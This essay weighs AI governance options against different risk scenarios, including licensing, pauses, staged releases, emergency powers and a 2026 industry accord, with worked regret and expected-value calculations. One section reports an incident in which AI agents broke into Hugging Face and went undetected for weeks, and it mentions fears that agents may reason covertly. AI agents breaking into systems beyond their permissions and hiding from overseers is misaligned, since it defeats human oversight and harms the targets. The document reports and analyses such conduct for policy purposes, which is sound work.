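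Even transparency, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, may have opposing effects in a race. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a theoretical model of firms deciding whether to stop racing. A firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or wait until it sees that the rival has stopped. Faster news about rivals makes stopping first more attractive, because the other firm responds sooner, but a firm also loses less by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore remove the incentive to stop first, and restore it only when the news travels fast enough. This result concerns news about whether a rival has stopped, so it is not an argument against reporting accidents.

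### Can a compromise remove the conflict?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between policies aimed at different AI risks is unlikely to work, because defending against a superintelligent system means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI often means spreading that control more widely.

Whether they are right depends on how much protection a partial restriction gives. In the worked example, licensing loses 20 points compared with no new rules in the benign world and gains 40 in the severe one. If we leave out the manageable world and assume that a restriction of strength x, between 0 and 1, produces that fraction of both effects, its regret is 20x in the benign world and 40(1 − x) in the severe one. The two are equal when x is two-thirds. Minimax regret therefore favours this compromise, which limits the largest regret to 13.3 points, compared with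 20 for full licensing and 40 for no new rules.

Expected value does not. If p is the probability of the severe world, the expected gain is

x × (60p − 20),

which is highest at full strength when p is above one-third and at zero strength when p is below it. Someone who follows expected value would choose a middle course only if the first steps of a restriction brought more protection, or did less harm, than the later ones.

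A compromise fails under both rules if a partial restriction gives no protection. If nine developers keep a dangerous kind of model private and a tenth publishes one, anyone can download it, and the restraint of the other nine achieves little. If a restriction at two-thirds strength leaves such a gap, it loses 13.3 points in the benign world and gains nothing in the severe one, so doing nothing dominates it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weaker for measures such as chip controls, where a partial restriction can still cause some delay.

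Other hedges vary a policy over time instead of weakening it. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, then added about 150 organisations in June. The delay gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. An executive order that President Trump signed that month also asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

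Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help defenders if officials do it well. However, a staged release can give defenders extra time only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The partners who get access first include some of the best-defended organisations, while Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

An expiry date limits the harm from an unnecessary restriction, but only if the harm ends when the law does. A small developer that closes because it cannot get a licence will probably not reopen when the licensing law expires. If the risks are severe, the law may also expire just as it becomes useful.

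A pilot scheme applies a rule to a few companies or a single field. Within months, it can show how much delay and paperwork the rule causes. It shows almost nothing about whether the rule prevents catastrophe, since the pilot period would most likely have passed without one anyway. A licensing pilot will therefore tend to make licensing look worse than it is. Nobody can run a pilot of open-weight release, because the first public copy is already a full release.

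Triggers come closest to resolving the conflict, because they let a government adopt one policy in the benign world and another in the severe one. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now while improving governments' readiness to change course. But changing course can prevent only future releases, so the trigger would have to fire before anyone published a dangerous model. Licences and chip controls suit this approach better, since a government can tighten or lift them as evidence arrives.

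### Are cheap measures too weak?

People who expect a catastrophe object that a measure modest enough for sceptics to accept may do little if the danger is real. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds this view. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, expect AI systems to become smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s, and say that developers have no robust way to control such systems. They compare four paths. In "off switch and halt", countries cooperate to build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Under a light touch, companies continue with little government intervention. Under threat of sabotage, countries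 hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that assume countries manage to carry out the halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. Barnett and Scher call the light-touch path "extremely unsafe", although it could include transparency rules and better protection of model weights. Most low-regret measures belong on that path.

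The worked example supports their complaint. In the severe world, capacity measures score 15 and the pause scores 60. For someone who puts the severe world at 90 per cent and the other two at 5 per cent each, the expected payoff is 8 for no new rules, 22.4 for capacity measures, 44.3 for licensing and 60 for the pause. Capacity measures are then much better than no new rules, but choosing them instead of the pause lowers the expected payoff by almost 38 points.

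That would matter less if a government could adopt capacity measures now and pause later. The fear is that weak measures use up the available time and political will. Suppose that in the severe world a government would pause in time with probability a if it had no capacity measures, and with probability b if it had them. A timely pause scores 60 either way, and without one the scores are 0 and 15. Capacity measures then do harm if

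15 + 45b < 60a.

If a pause had a 50 per cent chance of happening without weak measures, they would do net harm only if they cut that chance below a third. If it had less than a 25 per cent chance, they would not do net harm even if they ruled it out entirely. The argument that weak measures crowd out strong ones therefore holds only if strong measures would have been reasonably likely without the weak ones.

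A draft bill in the US Congress is an example of such a trade. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from June 2026, describes the bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed. It would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year, require transparency, and make leading developers hire independent auditors. In return, it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Several AI safety groups opposed it. If Congress then passed nothing stronger, the states could not fill the gap. Leicht supported the bill because it would start building the federal institutions that any stronger policy needs, and a better bill would take time.

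A similar gap can appear between someone's predictions and their proposals. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, published in Transformer, criticises Anthropic's chief executive for warning of a civilisational catastrophe while proposing to start with transparency laws. The two are consistent if these laws are a first step towards something that could prevent the catastrophe, but the critic can fairly ask what the next step is and what would make a government take it.

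Barnett and Scher provide much of the reply themselves. Their "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting AI development on demand. They think building it should be uncontroversial even without agreement on a halt, because it would also help against terrorism and other national security threats. So they, too, want governments to build capacity first and decide on its use later. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the supporters of a July 2026 statement, reproduced by Clark, that similarly says society may need "the option to buy time".

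This reply works only if governments build the right capacity. An agency that reads incident reports may know that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop anyone from training another. A halt would require governments to know where the chips are, agree with other countries on what to prohibit, and check compliance. That is a much larger undertaking than hiring testers. IFP, a US think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, whereas Clark, summarising a RAND paper on US strategy, concludes that even keeping options open requires a great deal of public spending.

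The pause could also sacrifice fewer benefits than the worked example assumes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. The more people could still gain from existing systems, the less such a halt would lose in the benign world. But it could last for decades, and enforcing it would require the kind of power that worries sceptics.

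### Do emergency powers keep growing?

Supporters of permissionless innovation hold that people should be free to build and release new technology unless someone shows that it will do serious harm. They can object to a reporting office or an early-access scheme because of what it makes possible. When Trump signed the June order, the policy writer Dean Ball called it a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", as Transformer reported. He also objected to the administration classifying the details. Ball agrees with Barnett and Scher that capacity makes stronger action easier, but disagrees with them about whether that is desirable.

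Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay develops this objection in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it restricts people because of harms that someone anticipates, without evidence that they have happened;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse;
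- it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. By this test, a legislature that requires accident reports is making fairly ordinary policy. A president who uses emergency powers to keep a model off the market because a criminal might misuse it needs a much stronger justification.

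Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people underestimate how hard it is to keep a technology out of the wrong hands. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such bottleneck. To keep dangerous AI scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps even which research people may publish. It would have to do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

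In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for its own use, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. By contrast, terrorist attacks with dynamite led to more government surveillance, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a case where society accepted the new powers.

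Events in 2026 support the claim that powers can grow without a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Leicht writes that officials also told OpenAI to delay a series of models, and that export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 took it off the market for a time. Under the June order, the National Security Agency helps decide which models the government examines before release. Leicht expects officials to overreach, retreat partway after protests, and keep some of the control each time.

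Leicht draws a different lesson from this than Ball does. He thinks the security risks are real and that governments will respond to them whatever anyone argues. He wants Congress to pass a limited law soon, because a law can define and restrain what officials now do informally. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the September 2001 attacks, as the kind of law that late action produces. He also wants civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share the work, so that secret services are not the only ones with the expertise. Someone worried mainly about government power could accept this argument for capacity measures.

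Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later. Besides the measures on their 2025 list, they recommend better defences for hospitals and power grids and rewards for people who report software flaws. They also consider audits common ground with people who don't see AI as a normal technology.

Their alternative, resilience, also has costs. They say it imposes none on AI companies, but taxpayers and the institutions that have to improve their defences would still pay. Resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is bad at these tasks. An emergency order is tempting because one official can issue it. Comparing working resilience with clumsy emergency powers therefore favours resilience too much, just as comparing a perfectly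 enforced pause with ordinary policymaking would favour the pause too much.

Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with Leicht about how well a government can control AI. Leicht says that AI, unlike encryption, depends on chips, large data centres and volatile investment, all of which a government can control. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals can match the best models within months. Both could be right, because controlling data centres may slow the training of new leading models without limiting the use of models that people have already downloaded. In that case, a government could halt frontier development more easily than it could keep existing abilities from criminals.

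Kapoor and Narayanan end by demanding that anyone who wants stronger powers say where those powers stop, for example whether they would require approval for every model release or restrict where AI researchers may travel. Legislators can answer such questions in advance by listing in law what an agency may not do. In the worked example, even a small rise in the chance of mistaken licensing can cancel the sceptic's benefit from preparing, so a credible limit on the agency's powers could be worth more to the sceptic than a cheaper reporting form.

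### Did the incidents of 2026 change either side's list?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, testing both sides' expectations. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting such cases.

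Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do. They also call for standards on how companies govern themselves and for more investment in "AI control", which means safeguards outside the model. These recommendations place firmer duties on developers than their position in 2025, when they warned that liability might discourage development.

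They still see the incidents as evidence that problems will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Many AI safety researchers conclude the opposite, because they expect later agents to learn to reason covertly.

The worked example shows why an incident might change a sceptic's mind about some policies but not others. Poor security or a deeper danger could explain the break-in equally well, so suppose such an event is equally likely in the manageable and severe worlds and less likely in the benign one. If it is at least 1.9 times as likely in those two worlds as in the benign one, the sceptic should switch from no new rules to capacity measures. To justify a switch to licensing, it would have to be 63 times as likely. No such event could make the pause the sceptic's best choice, because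 it raises the probabilities of the manageable and severe worlds by the same factor.

Others think people read too much into the episode. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly and that commentators repeated the industry's own story about how powerful the agents were. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. They want investigators to focus on how managers designed and ran the tests. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. If these critics are right, the incident supports holding companies responsible in the ordinary way, which could be worthwhile even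 in the benign world.

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) goes further and suggests that society should welcome such accidents. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The comparison supports incident reporting, but it assumes that the early accidents are small enough to survive. Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, was troubled that agents had operated undetected for weeks, and he expected criminals to deploy swarms of them on purpose.

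### What did the White House accord add?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, appoint an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

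The accord weakens one objection to compulsory audits, since a law requiring the same audits would add little burden for companies that had already promised them. RAND's panel put mandatory audits among the least promising measures in early 2025, before the companies made these commitments. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

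A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. Sceptics may see this as another way to expand obligations without a vote. But the companies agreed to these obligations publicly, which distinguishes the accord from a private request to delay a model.

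Someone who expects catastrophe has less reason to be satisfied with the accord. None of the four layers lets anyone outside a company stop the company from training or releasing a model. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits of very different strictness. In the terms of the worked example, the accord is closer to capacity measures than to licensing, and it doesn't prevent most of the losses in the severe world.

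After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but how much governments and rival experts learn about the models will depend on what the auditors may examine and how much of their findings the companies publish.
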